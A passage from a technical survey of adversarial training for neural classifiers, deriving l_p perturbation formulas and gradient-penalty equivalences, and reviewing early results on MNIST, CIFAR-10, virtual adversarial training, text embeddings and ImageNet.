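3. Equality requires |δᵢ|ᵖ/‖δ‖_pᵖ = |gᵢ|^q/‖g‖_q^q for every i. Each δᵢ must also have the same sign as gᵢ, and δ must use the whole budget, so ‖δ‖_p = ε.
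4. Solving for δᵢ, and using q/p = q − 1, gives

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

Substituting this into gᵀδ gives ε · Σ|gᵢ|^q/‖g‖_q^(q−1) = ε‖g‖_q, so the perturbation attains the bound. Lyu and colleagues write the exponent as 1/(p − 1), which equals q − 1.

The formula divides by zero when every entry of g is zero. In that case, the linear approximation predicts no change in the loss for any perturbation, so the natural choice is δ = 0. A damaging perturbation may still exist further from the input, so g = 0 does not mean the input is safe.

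### The max norm, the l_2 norm and the l_1 norm

For p = ∞, the exponent q − 1 is zero, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, which is FGSM.

For p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes δ = εg/‖g‖₂, a step of length ε along the gradient. The l_2 norm is the only l_p norm that treats all directions in the input space alike. Lyu and colleagues preferred it partly for that reason, and it also gave them their lowest error on ordinary test digits.

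As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the largest gradients. At p = 1, if entry k has the largest absolute gradient, the solution is

δₖ = ε · sign(gₖ), and δᵢ = 0 for every other i.

If several entries tie for the largest absolute gradient, any division of the budget among them works, as long as each moves in the direction of its gradient. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, found that the limit of the general formula divides the budget equally among the tied entries.

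The formula that Lyu and colleagues print for p = 1 omits the absolute values and the sign. It gives +ε to the entry with the largest gradient, even if another entry has a negative gradient of larger magnitude. If several entries tie for the largest gradient, it gives each the full ε, which would exceed the budget.

The gradient g = (3, −4, 0) shows how the solution depends on p:

| p | q | Best perturbation | Rise in the linearised loss |
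|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | ε · (0, −1, 0) | 4ε |
| 2 | 2 | ε · (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 5ε |
| 4 | 4/3 | ε · (0.798, −0.878, 0) | about 5.91ε |
| ∞ | 1 | ε · (1, −1, 0) | 7ε |

For p = 1, the formula as printed would instead raise the first entry by ε, for a rise of only 3ε.

For p = 4, the dual norm is (3^(4/3) + 4^(4/3))^(3/4) = 5.906. The first entry is then ε(3/5.906)^(1/3) = 0.798ε and the second is −ε(4/5.906)^(1/3) = −0.878ε. The first pixel moves (3/4)^(q−1) times as far as the second. This ratio is 0.75 at p = 2 and 0.91 at p = 4, but only 0.06 at p = 1.1, where q = 11. A p slightly above 1 therefore gives almost the same step as p = 1.

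### Comparing budgets

The value in the table rises from 4ε to 7ε because the max-norm ball is larger at equal ε, not because the max-norm attack is more efficient. A fair comparison needs a different budget for each norm. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* uses the following budgets for CIFAR-10, where one pixel step is 1/255 of the brightness range.

| Budget | Change to each of the 3,072 values if spread evenly | Largest change to one value | Predicted rise if every gradient entry has size a |
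|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 in l_∞ | 7.7 pixel steps | 0.03 | 92a |
| 0.5 in l_2 | 2.3 pixel steps | 0.5 | 28a |
| 12 in l_1 | 1.0 pixel step | 1, the full range | 12a |

The order reverses for a gradient with a single non-zero entry of size a. The max-norm budget allows a predicted rise of 0.03a, the l_2 budget 0.5a, and the l_1 budget up to a. The relative strength of the budgets therefore depends on how the gradient is spread over the image, so no fixed factor converts a budget in one norm to an equivalent budget in another.

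Robustness under one budget may also give little protection under another. In the MNIST experiments of the same paper, the budgets were 0.3 in l_∞, 2.0 in l_2 and 10 in l_1:

| Training perturbations | Accuracy under l_∞ attacks | Under l_2 attacks | Under l_1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| l_2 | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% |
| l_1 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% |

These failures are possible because none of the three balls contains another. For example, a corner of the max-norm ball has an l_2 length of 8.4, more than the l_2 limit of 2. The paper's method trains on attacks in all three norms and gives more weight to whichever attack currently does the most damage. Its accuracy was 64.1% when an image counted as correct only if it withstood the attacks in every norm.

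### Training on perturbed inputs as a gradient penalty

Since the best perturbation raises the linearised loss by exactly ε‖g‖_q, the inner maximisation disappears from the training objective:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε‖gᵢ‖_q ],

where gᵢ is now the whole input gradient for training example i. Training against max-norm perturbations therefore approximately penalises the l_1 norm of the gradient, and training against l_1 perturbations penalises its largest absolute entry. Lyu and colleagues disliked both extremes. They considered the l_1 penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions equally, and they objected that the l_∞ penalty acts on only one direction at a time.

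Double backpropagation, a technique from the early 1990s, adds the squared l_2 norm of the input gradient g directly to the loss as a penalty. One backward pass computes g, and a second differentiates through the first to find how g depends on the weights. Training on perturbed inputs avoids this second differentiation, but to first order it has the same effect on the weights as the penalty ε‖g‖_q.

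To see why, let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which records how each entry of g changes with each weight. If δ stays fixed, the weight gradient of the perturbed loss is

∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ ∇_θ L(θ, x, y) + Mδ.

The weight gradient of the penalised loss is ∇_θ L(θ, x, y) + εMv, where v is the derivative of ‖g‖_q with respect to g. Its entries are vᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1), so εv equals the l_p-FGSM perturbation δ. The weight gradients of the penalised loss and the loss on perturbed inputs therefore differ only by terms of order ε², wherever these derivatives exist. Training on perturbed inputs obtains Mδ from the difference between gradients at two nearby inputs, whereas double backpropagation computes the second derivatives explicitly.

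The calculation also justifies holding δ fixed during the weight update, as FGSM training does. To first order, the dependence of δ on the weights contributes nothing to the update, because δ is already the best choice for the current gradient.

The methods diverge when ε is not small. A penalty depends only on the slope of the loss at the training example, so a network could satisfy it with a loss that is flat there and steep a short distance away. Training on x + δ uses the loss at one other point in the ball, which includes the effect of any curvature between the two points but leaves the rest of the ball unchecked. The squared penalty of double backpropagation also differs in strength, because its effect weakens in proportion to ‖g‖₂ as the gradient shrinks.

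Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, stated the equivalence up to order ε² and compared two kinds of one-step training. They trained a ResNeXt-34 network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with l_2 PGD, a multi-step gradient attack. All versions of the network had about 4% error on unaltered images.

| Training | Error at l_2 distance 0.1 | Median l_2 distance to an adversarial example | Largest gradient length on test images |
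|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 0.09 | 85.2 |
| FGSM | 24.6% | 0.18 | 35.8 |
| One-step l_2 | 13.5% | 0.30 | 32.1 |

Both kinds of training shortened the gradient and improved robustness, as the penalty view predicts. The l_2 version had an advantage in this test because it penalizes the same norm that limits the attack. The attack distance was only a fifth of the later standard l_2 budget of 0.5, so the result supports the approximation mainly at small budgets.

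Finlay and colleagues then added a penalty on the largest gradient norm in each batch of training images. Combined with one-step l_2 training and an extra layer that limits the class scores, the penalty increased the median distance to 0.56 but lowered the error at distance 0.1 only slightly, to 12.1%.

Roth and colleagues proved a related equivalence for multi-step attacks. They used the l_p-FGSM formula for each step of PGD and measured damage by the change in all the class scores. If the network is linear in the neighbourhood that the attack explores, training against this attack is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all the scores. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the linearised network can amplify a perturbation.

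### Linear models, where the equivalence is exact

Researchers in robust optimisation had derived exact results of this kind before anyone applied them to neural networks. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst l_p perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖_q, so the worst-case logistic loss is ζ(ε‖w‖_q − margin). This generalises the max-norm formula, and the weight norm is again inside the loss function.

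Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found an attack that moves the penalty outside. An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero for examples with a margin of at least 1. Xu and colleagues let the attacker perturb all the training examples but limited the sum of the perturbation norms to c. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the worst-case total loss is exactly

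c‖w‖_q + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ).

The proof relies on at least one example always being on the wrong side of the boundary. Its hinge loss is already positive, so using the whole budget on it raises the total loss by c‖w‖_q. Dividing the budget among several examples cannot raise the total by more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. If the data are separable, some of the budget may reduce wide margins without increasing the loss, so the formula is only an upper bound.

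Suppose that ‖w‖_q = 2, c = 0.5, and three examples have margins of 3, 1.5 and −0.2. Their ordinary hinge losses are 0, 0 and 1.2. An attacker with a budget of c shared across the examples perturbs only the third and raises the total loss to 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2. With a separate budget of 0.5 for each example, as in adversarial training, the losses become 0, 0.5 and 2.2, for a total of 2.7.

Ordinary weight regularisation thus corresponds to a weaker attacker than the one in adversarial training. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too conservative, because random disturbances seldom affect every example in the worst way at once. This is a good argument about noise, but an attacker who alters inputs after training can use the full budget on each input, so separate budgets suit adversarial examples better.

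Forghani and Sadoghi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, later gave a counterexample to a theorem in the original paper that relates perturbations of the inputs to perturbations of the transformed features used by kernel SVMs. The counterexample does not concern the equivalence for linear classifiers.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved a similar equivalence for linear regression. Lasso adds an l_1 penalty to the regression error, which sets many coefficients to zero. Let A be the data matrix, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let b contain the target values. If an attacker can change column i by up to cᵢ in l_2 length, the largest possible length of the error vector is

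‖b − Aw‖₂ + Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|.

The attacker reaches this value by changing every column along the direction of the current error, so that the changes add up. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents the result as a standard theorem. Xu and colleagues showed that a joint limit on the sizes of the column changes can produce any norm penalty, because the penalty is the dual of the norm used in the limit. These theorems limit the changes to each feature across all the examples, while adversarial training limits the changes to each example across all its features.

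Lyu and colleagues remarked that even linear regression has no easy exact solution under their min-max objective. That is right for a model with several outputs, since one perturbation changes all the errors together. With one output, the answer is simple. If the error is r, the attacker can increase its absolute value by ε‖w‖_q, so the worst squared error is

(|r| + ε‖w‖_q)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q².

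*Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) averaged this expression over normally distributed inputs and obtained a closed formula for any norm. The linear approximation keeps the first two terms and drops the third. When the model fits an example perfectly, r and the input gradient are both zero, so the approximation gives a worst-case loss of zero, although the true value is ε²‖w‖_q².

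### The size of the Taylor error

For a loss with continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ, x + δ, y) = L(θ, x, y) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. If the direction of δ stays the same, halving ε divides the leading error term by four.

The two-pixel network shows this scaling. Its score is linear throughout the ball, so all the curvature comes from the loss function. At ε = 0.1, the true loss at the FGSM point exceeds the linear prediction by 0.098, and the second-order term accounts for 0.093 of this. Halving ε to 0.05 reduces the difference to 0.024.

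In many dimensions the error can be much larger. If λ is the largest curvature in any direction, the second-order term is at most ½λ‖δ‖₂². The bound depends on the l_2 length of the perturbation, even when a different norm limits the attack. Three budgets give very different bounds:

- A perturbation with an l_2 budget of 0.5 has a bound of 0.125λ.
- A corner of the max-norm ball at ε = 8/255 in 3,072 dimensions, with its l_2 length of 1.74, has a bound of 1.51λ, twelve times larger.
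- In an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, a common size for ImageNet, the same ε gives a length of 12.2 and a bound of 74λ.

For a gradient g of fixed l_2 length, the predicted rise ε‖g‖₁ grows at most as √d, where d is the number of dimensions, while the bound on the error grows as d. A perturbation of at most a few steps per pixel value looks small to a person, but it can move the input well beyond the region where the loss is nearly linear.

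Most perturbations do not reach this bound. For a ReLU network with ten classes, the scores are linear close to x, so the curvature comes only from the cross-entropy loss and is confined to a space of at most nine dimensions. A random perturbation lies mostly outside this space, but the input gradient always lies in it, so an attack that follows the gradient is much more likely than random noise to meet strong curvature.

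Lyu and colleagues estimated the second-order term for p = 2 by replacing H with ggᵀ, which gives ½ε²‖g‖₂². They compared it with training on Gaussian noise, which on average leaves only a second-order penalty on the curvature. But replacing H with ggᵀ leaves out part of the curvature. For the FGSM step in the two-pixel network, it gives 0.051 instead of 0.093.

An error in the predicted loss does no harm if the attack still chooses the right perturbation, as it does in logistic regression. More generally, suppose the linear approximation is off by at most R everywhere in the ball. The true loss at the l_p-FGSM point is then at most R below its predicted value, and the worst loss in the ball is at most R above that value, so the one-step attack comes within 2R of the maximum. One step is enough for training if R is small, but the bound guarantees little when R is large.

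ReLU networks also have kinks where a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps. In the two-pixel network, the first hidden unit switches off when FGSM reaches ε = 0.275. With ε = 0.4, the linear approximation predicts a score of −3.0 at the corner of the square, but the true score is −2.0. The corner is no longer the worst point because, once the unit is off, darkening the first pixel further raises the score. The best attack darkens it by only 0.233 and lowers the score to −2.17. FGSM misses this attack because it uses the gradient only at the starting point.

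A bound with no Taylor error term requires the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, which is hard to compute. Finlay and colleagues estimated the steepest slope of their ResNeXt networks' outputs by sampling test images. Their CIFAR-10 estimates ranged from 1.3 to 13.7, but sampling can miss steeper points. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a guaranteed upper bound, which was at least 10¹² for every network they considered. Adversarial training can reduce the Taylor error itself. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were significantly more linear around the data than ordinary ones.

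### Pixel limits and one-value steps

The closed form ignores the constraint that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. For the max norm, clipping the FGSM image to this range gives the exact solution to the linearised problem with the constraint included. This works because each pixel still has its own interval of allowed changes, and the best choice is the end of that interval that raises the linearised loss.

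For other norms, clipping leaves unused some of the budget that other pixels could use. In the example with g = (3, −4, 0), if the second pixel is already black and the first has room to become brighter, the best remaining perturbation is ε · (1, 0, 0) for all three standard norms, with a predicted rise of 3ε.

| p | Perturbation after clipping | Predicted rise | Best possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
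| ∞ | ε · (1, 0, 0) | 3ε | 3ε |
| 2 | ε · (0.6, 0, 0) | 1.8ε | 3ε |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3ε |

The FGSM step still gives the largest possible rise in the linearized loss after clipping, but clipping can cancel the l_1 step completely. For p = 2, the correct solution multiplies the gradient by a common factor, clips each entry to its pixel limits, and increases the factor until the perturbation has length ε. For p = 1, the attacker takes the pixel with the largest absolute gradient and moves it to its limit in the direction that raises the loss, then does the same with the next largest, until the budget is used up or every pixel with a nonzero gradient has reached its limit.

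After each step, a multi-step attack must return to the nearest point that satisfies both the norm limit and the pixel limits. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* derives this projection. For p = 2, it shrinks all the changes by a common factor and clips them to the pixel limits. For p = 1, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, sets any that would become negative to zero, and clips the rest. In both cases, a simple numerical search finds this factor or amount.

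Pixel limits are the most obvious reason why the l_1 closed form works poorly on images. With a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, the formula would change a single colour value by 12, although the range is only 1. After clipping, the attack uses at most a twelfth of its budget, or about 4% if the value starts at mid-grey and can move by only 0.5.

The linear approximation is also least reliable for such large moves, because the network may respond quite differently long before a value has moved from black to white. Using the l_1 budget on twelve full-range changes gives a perturbation with an l_2 length of 3.46, about twice that of the max-norm corner at 8/255. The bound on its second-order error is 6λ, four times the bound for that corner.

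Training on one-value perturbations is also weak because the corresponding penalty acts only on the largest entry of the gradient. When that entry shrinks, another of the 3,072 becomes the largest. An l_1 attack can avoid much of this problem by making small changes to many of the values with large gradients and recomputing the gradient after each step, but this requires more than one gradient computation per image.

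## 2014 to 2017: adversarial training as a regulariser

A regulariser is a change to training that aims to lower error on new data, often by fitting the training set less closely. Training on slightly perturbed inputs acts roughly like a gradient penalty, so it might regularise a network as well as protect it against adversarial examples. Several early papers promoted it mainly as a regulariser and reported lower error on unaltered images and text. The strength of the evidence varies widely, and the first gain reported for FGSM training was ten fewer misclassified handwritten digits.

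### The 2014 result on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues applied adversarial training to a maxout network that already used dropout. On the permutation-invariant version of MNIST, in which a network may not use the arrangement of the pixels, training on FGSM examples lowered the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

They then made several changes together:

- They widened each layer from 240 units to 1,600.
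- They decided when to stop training by the error on FGSM versions of the validation images, because the error on ordinary validation images had become too flat to guide them.
- They used this rule to choose the number of passes through the data, then retrained on all 60,000 training images.

Over five runs with different random seeds, four networks had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the wider network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

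The drop from 0.94% to 0.782% therefore reflects a larger network and a new stopping rule as well as adversarial training. The drop from 1.14% to 0.782% is a better comparison because the width is the same, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not say which stopping rule produced the 1.14%. Retraining on all the images probably matters less, since Lyu and colleagues say the original maxout experiments followed the same two stages.

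The MNIST test set has 10,000 digits, so the first improvement was from 94 mistakes to 84. Both networks classified the same digits, so the significance of the difference depends on how many digits only one of them got wrong, which Goodfellow and colleagues did not report. If there were more than 26, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Their five later runs differed by up to six mistakes because of the random seed alone. The drop from 1.14% to 0.782% is 36 fewer mistakes, about 2.6 standard errors even if the two counts are treated as independent, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

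Goodfellow and colleagues called their final figure the best result reported for this version of MNIST, but statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% error of a deep Boltzmann machine (a generative model) with dropout. The two results differ by about one misclassified digit.

Other work on MNIST gives further reasons for caution. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) warned that the dataset has no separate development set, which tempts researchers to tune their methods on the test digits. *Cold Case* (2019), which reconstructs 50,000 test digits missing from the standard set, discusses confidence intervals before making its comparisons because MNIST error rates are so low. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), many different convolutional networks can now easily get error rates below 0.5%. In *Adversarial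 Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), the clean accuracies of four MNIST networks differ by at most ten digits, the same margin as in 2014, and the paper calls their ordering inconclusive.

### Experiments with l_2 perturbations

Lyu and colleagues tested their preferred case, p = 2, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose the budget, ε = 1, using a network with two layers of 600 sigmoid units, which had a test error of 0.93%. They applied the same budget to maxout networks with dropout without changing the other settings. For CIFAR-10 they doubled the budget, because its images have about four times as many values as MNIST images and l_2 length grows with the square root of the number of values.

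| Network and data | Test error without perturbations | p = ∞ | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout, MNIST | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| Convolutional maxout, MNIST | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Small convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10, 40,000 training images | 14.05% | not tested | 13.26% |
| Same network, 50,000 training images | 12.93% | not tested | 12.28% |

The first row supports the 2014 claim better than the 0.782% does, because the gain came without a wider network or a new stopping rule. But most of the figures in the second column came from earlier publications, so the rows compare networks that different people trained. The convolutional MNIST result is a difference of six test images, and p = 2 beats p = ∞ there by two. On CIFAR-10 the final gain is 65 images in 10,000. Lyu and colleagues gave no spread over repeated runs, and their table of noise tests lists the ordinary CIFAR-10 network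 at 13.08%, while their main table lists it at 12.93%.

The effect is clearer in those noise tests. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 on the test digits, the fully connected maxout network had an error of 2.42% after ordinary training and 1.29% after l_2 training. For the convolutional network, the error fell from 20.17% to 14.36%. On CIFAR-10, the two errors were almost the same with this noise, at 16.88% and 16.80%.

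### Virtual adversarial training

Both forms of adversarial training need the correct label, because the perturbation has to raise the loss on that label. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) removed this requirement by using the perturbation that most changes the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) can therefore use unlabelled data, which is often far more plentiful.

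VAT measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model assigns class k a probability of pₖ at x and qₖ at x + δ, the divergence is

D(δ) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The inner maximisation is now to maximise D(δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The l_p-FGSM formula fails here. D has its minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and the first-order approximation gives no direction at all. The leading term is the second-order one:

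D(δ) ≈ ½δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian of D at δ = 0. This expression is largest when δ has length ε and points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ₁. Its value is then ½ε²λ₁.

Computing the eigenvectors of H directly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs. Power iteration avoids this by starting from a random direction d and repeatedly replacing d with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component of d along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component along the leading eigenvector comes to dominate. The algorithm doesn't have to compute H, because the gradient of D at a tiny displacement ξd is approximately ξHd.

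With one power iteration, training on a batch goes as follows:

1. Compute the class probabilities at each x and hold them fixed.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Compute the gradient g of D at δ = ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶.
4. Set δ = εg/‖g‖₂.
5. Compute D(δ) and differentiate it with respect to the weights, treating δ as fixed.
6. Add the result to the gradient of the ordinary loss on the labelled examples, and update the weights.

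Miyato and colleagues also tried including the derivative of δ with respect to the weights in step 5. It was so volatile that the regularisation stopped working, and ignoring it gave lower test error. The whole procedure takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

The two-pixel network from the first section shows what VAT does. Near the image, the score is 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.3, and class A has a probability p of 0.646. The Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ with w = (5, −4), and its only non-zero eigenvalue is 0.229 × 41 = 9.38. One iteration finds the eigenvector exactly, unless the starting direction happens to be perpendicular to it. But w and −w are equally good answers, and the random start decides between them. With ε = 0.1:

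- From d = (0, 1), the method finds δ = (−0.078, +0.062), the same perturbation as the l_2 attack. The probability of class A falls to 0.490, and D is 0.049.
- From d = (1, 0), it finds the opposite perturbation. The probability of the correct class rises to 0.776, and D is 0.044.

The second-order approximation predicts 0.047 in both cases. VAT therefore also discourages changes that make the model more certain of the right answer, which ordinary adversarial training never does.

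### VAT against random perturbations

The most useful supervised experiment in this literature compares several methods on the same network. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with four hidden layers, tuned each method on 10,000 validation images and averaged ten runs. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) republished the results with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points.

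| Training | MNIST test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11% |
| Random perturbations | 0.84% |
| Adversarial, l_∞ | 0.79% |
| Adversarial, l_2 | 0.71% |
| VAT | 0.64% |

The random version replaces the VAT perturbation with one in a random direction and penalises the same divergence. It classifies 27 more test digits correctly, compared with 32 more for l_∞ adversarial training. A well-tuned random perturbation therefore provides most of the benefit of l_∞ adversarial training on ordinary digits, although random noise had done almost nothing to protect networks from FGSM. The direction itself may contribute more to the l_2 and VAT results, but the standard deviations measure only variation between training runs, since every run used the same test digits.

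On average, a random perturbation of length ε gives a second-order penalty of ½ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues of H, divided by the number of input dimensions. For a ReLU network with ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so on MNIST this penalty is at most 9/784, or about 1%, of the VAT penalty at the same ε. Random perturbations have to be longer to compensate, so the 2017 search for the best length went up to 50 for random perturbations and 5 for VAT.

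Random directions also make the weight gradient noisier. To check whether this noise explained VAT's advantage, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations per update and tuned the strength of the penalty. Random perturbation training still did worse than VAT on MNIST, which suggests that choosing the most sensitive direction helps beyond reducing gradient noise.

On CIFAR-10 with all the labels, the error fell from 6.67% with dropout alone to 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with VAT, averaged over three runs. Miyato and colleagues deliberately chose a middling architecture to isolate the effect of the method. DenseNet, a 190-layer network, had a published error of 3.46%, so a better architecture reduced the error several times as much as the regulariser did. These experiments did not show whether the gain from VAT would persist on such a network.

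### Learning from unlabelled images

VAT made its largest gains when labels were scarce. The penalty on an unlabelled image is greatest when the decision boundary passes close to it. Training therefore tends to push the boundary out of dense clusters of images and into the gaps between them, and the few labels then determine each cluster's class.

In the 2015 experiments, Miyato and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 100 labelled digits and used nearly all the rest of the training set without labels. The test error was 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for a plain network trained only on the labelled digits. With 1,000 labels, the error fell from 7.25% to 1.36%. On NORB, a set of photographs of objects in five categories, the error with 1,000 labels fell from 20.00% to 9.88%.

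The 2017 experiments added random perturbations as a control. They also used convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Data | Labelled images | Random perturbations | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

Using a larger network and adding a term that rewards confident predictions reduced the errors to 4.28% on SVHN and 13.15% on CIFAR-10. Randomly shifting the training images slightly, and also mirroring them for CIFAR-10, reduced the errors further to 3.86% and 10.55%. Miyato and colleagues reported these as the best semi-supervised results on the two datasets. On MNIST with 100 labels, several methods based on generative models had lower errors than VAT, the lowest being 0.93%.

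On MNIST with 1,000 labels, the test errors of VAT and random perturbations differ by only 31 digits, which could be chance. The other differences in the table are far too large to be explained by the choice of test sample. However, the table understates how many labels were used. The MNIST experiments with 100 labelled training digits used another 1,000 labelled digits to choose ε, which a practitioner with only 100 labels could not have done.

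Oliver, Odena and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one framework for *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) and raised two wider objections. Papers often underreported how well a simple baseline could do without unlabelled data, and performance could fall sharply when the unlabelled set contained images from other classes or sources. The first objection is relevant to the 2015 comparisons with a plain network. VAT did well in the re-evaluation, which *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) cites as evidence of VAT's state-of-the-art performance.

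### Perturbing word embeddings

Words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore perturbed the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. They joined a document's embeddings into one long vector s and took an l_2 step along the gradient of the loss with respect to s, so all the words shared a single perturbation budget. The VAT version used one power iteration on the same vector.

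During this training, a network could make its embeddings so large that a perturbation of length ε became negligible. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same problem in 2014 when they perturbed hidden layers, where units without an upper limit produced larger activations. Miyato and colleagues kept the embeddings from growing this way by rescaling them to a mean of zero and a variance of one, with each word weighted by its frequency.

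A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any actual word, so an attacker could not submit one as text. The paper therefore proposes the method only as a regulariser, not as a defence. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a document word by word, and all versions started from the same kind of language-model pretraining.

| Task | Test documents | Baseline error | Adversarial | VAT | Both |
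|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 25,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec, product reviews | 24,897 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1, news topics | 49,838 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, review snippets | 1,066 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia, Wikipedia topics | 70,000 | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not tested |

The IMDB result is stronger evidence than the MNIST result. Adversarial training corrected a net 295 reviews, about five standard errors if the two error counts are independent. Random perturbations of the labelled reviews reduced the error only to 7.20%. Adding unlabelled reviews brought it to 6.78%, still worse than adversarial training without them.

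Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", presumably because the two words appear in the same grammatical positions, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth-nearest. This made it harder for a small step in embedding space to reverse the meaning of a review.

Rotten Tomatoes is the exception, since VAT alone made the classifier worse. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on the unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on a small number of short labelled snippets. The unlabelled text also came from a different source, Amazon reviews, which may have contributed, given Oliver and colleagues' later findings on mismatched images. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) used the l_2 embedding perturbation as part of a combined training objective.

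### Early explanations of the gain

The same perturbation can widen a margin, supply a difficult example and flatten the loss near the data, so test error alone cannot show why these methods help. The early papers emphasised different effects.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the adversarial penalty in logistic regression fades as the margin grows. Lyu and colleagues likewise argued that gradient perturbations regularise a model only where it performs poorly. This explains why adversarial training does less damage than a weight penalty, but not why it should improve on training with no penalty. In the 2014 experiments, an l_1 weight penalty small enough to permit training had no regularising effect.

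VAT complicates the margin account. For logistic regression, its penalty is approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖₂², which becomes small when the model is confident, even if the model is wrong. VAT still had the lowest error in the MNIST comparison, so a penalty can evidently reduce error without depending on the correct label.

Lyu and colleagues offered some visual support for the other idea in the 2014 paper, that adversarial training works by selecting hard examples. When they magnified their l_2 perturbations tenfold, a 2 lost its lower right corner and came to look like a 7, and a 3 began to close into an 8. The perturbations pushed digits towards the classes they most resembled. Correcting errors on arbitrary inputs does not have the same regularising effect. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it no longer made confident predictions on Gaussian noise images, its test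 error did not fall significantly.

Miyato and colleagues attributed the gain to smoothness near the data. In 2015, they tested this on two artificial problems with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Adversarial training and VAT were the only methods that produced sensible boundaries on both. They noted that weight penalties, dropout and random perturbations could make a model equally smooth, but less accurate, by flattening it everywhere.

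On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues found that the ε with the best validation accuracy produced images "on the verge of total corruption". An ε chosen to reduce ordinary test error can therefore be much larger than one chosen to model an imperceptible attack.

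## 2016 to 2018: why one step was not enough

Early tests of adversarial training mostly attacked a network with the same one-step method used to train it, which can make the network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues pointed to a result from Shaham and colleagues, who had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can label. The reported accuracy was therefore high only because the attack was weak. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers found the same problem in networks trained at realistic budgets.

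### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small images to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and gave these a weight of 0.3 relative to the clean images. A network trained with one fixed perturbation size ε was robust only at that size, so they drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 pixel intensity levels.

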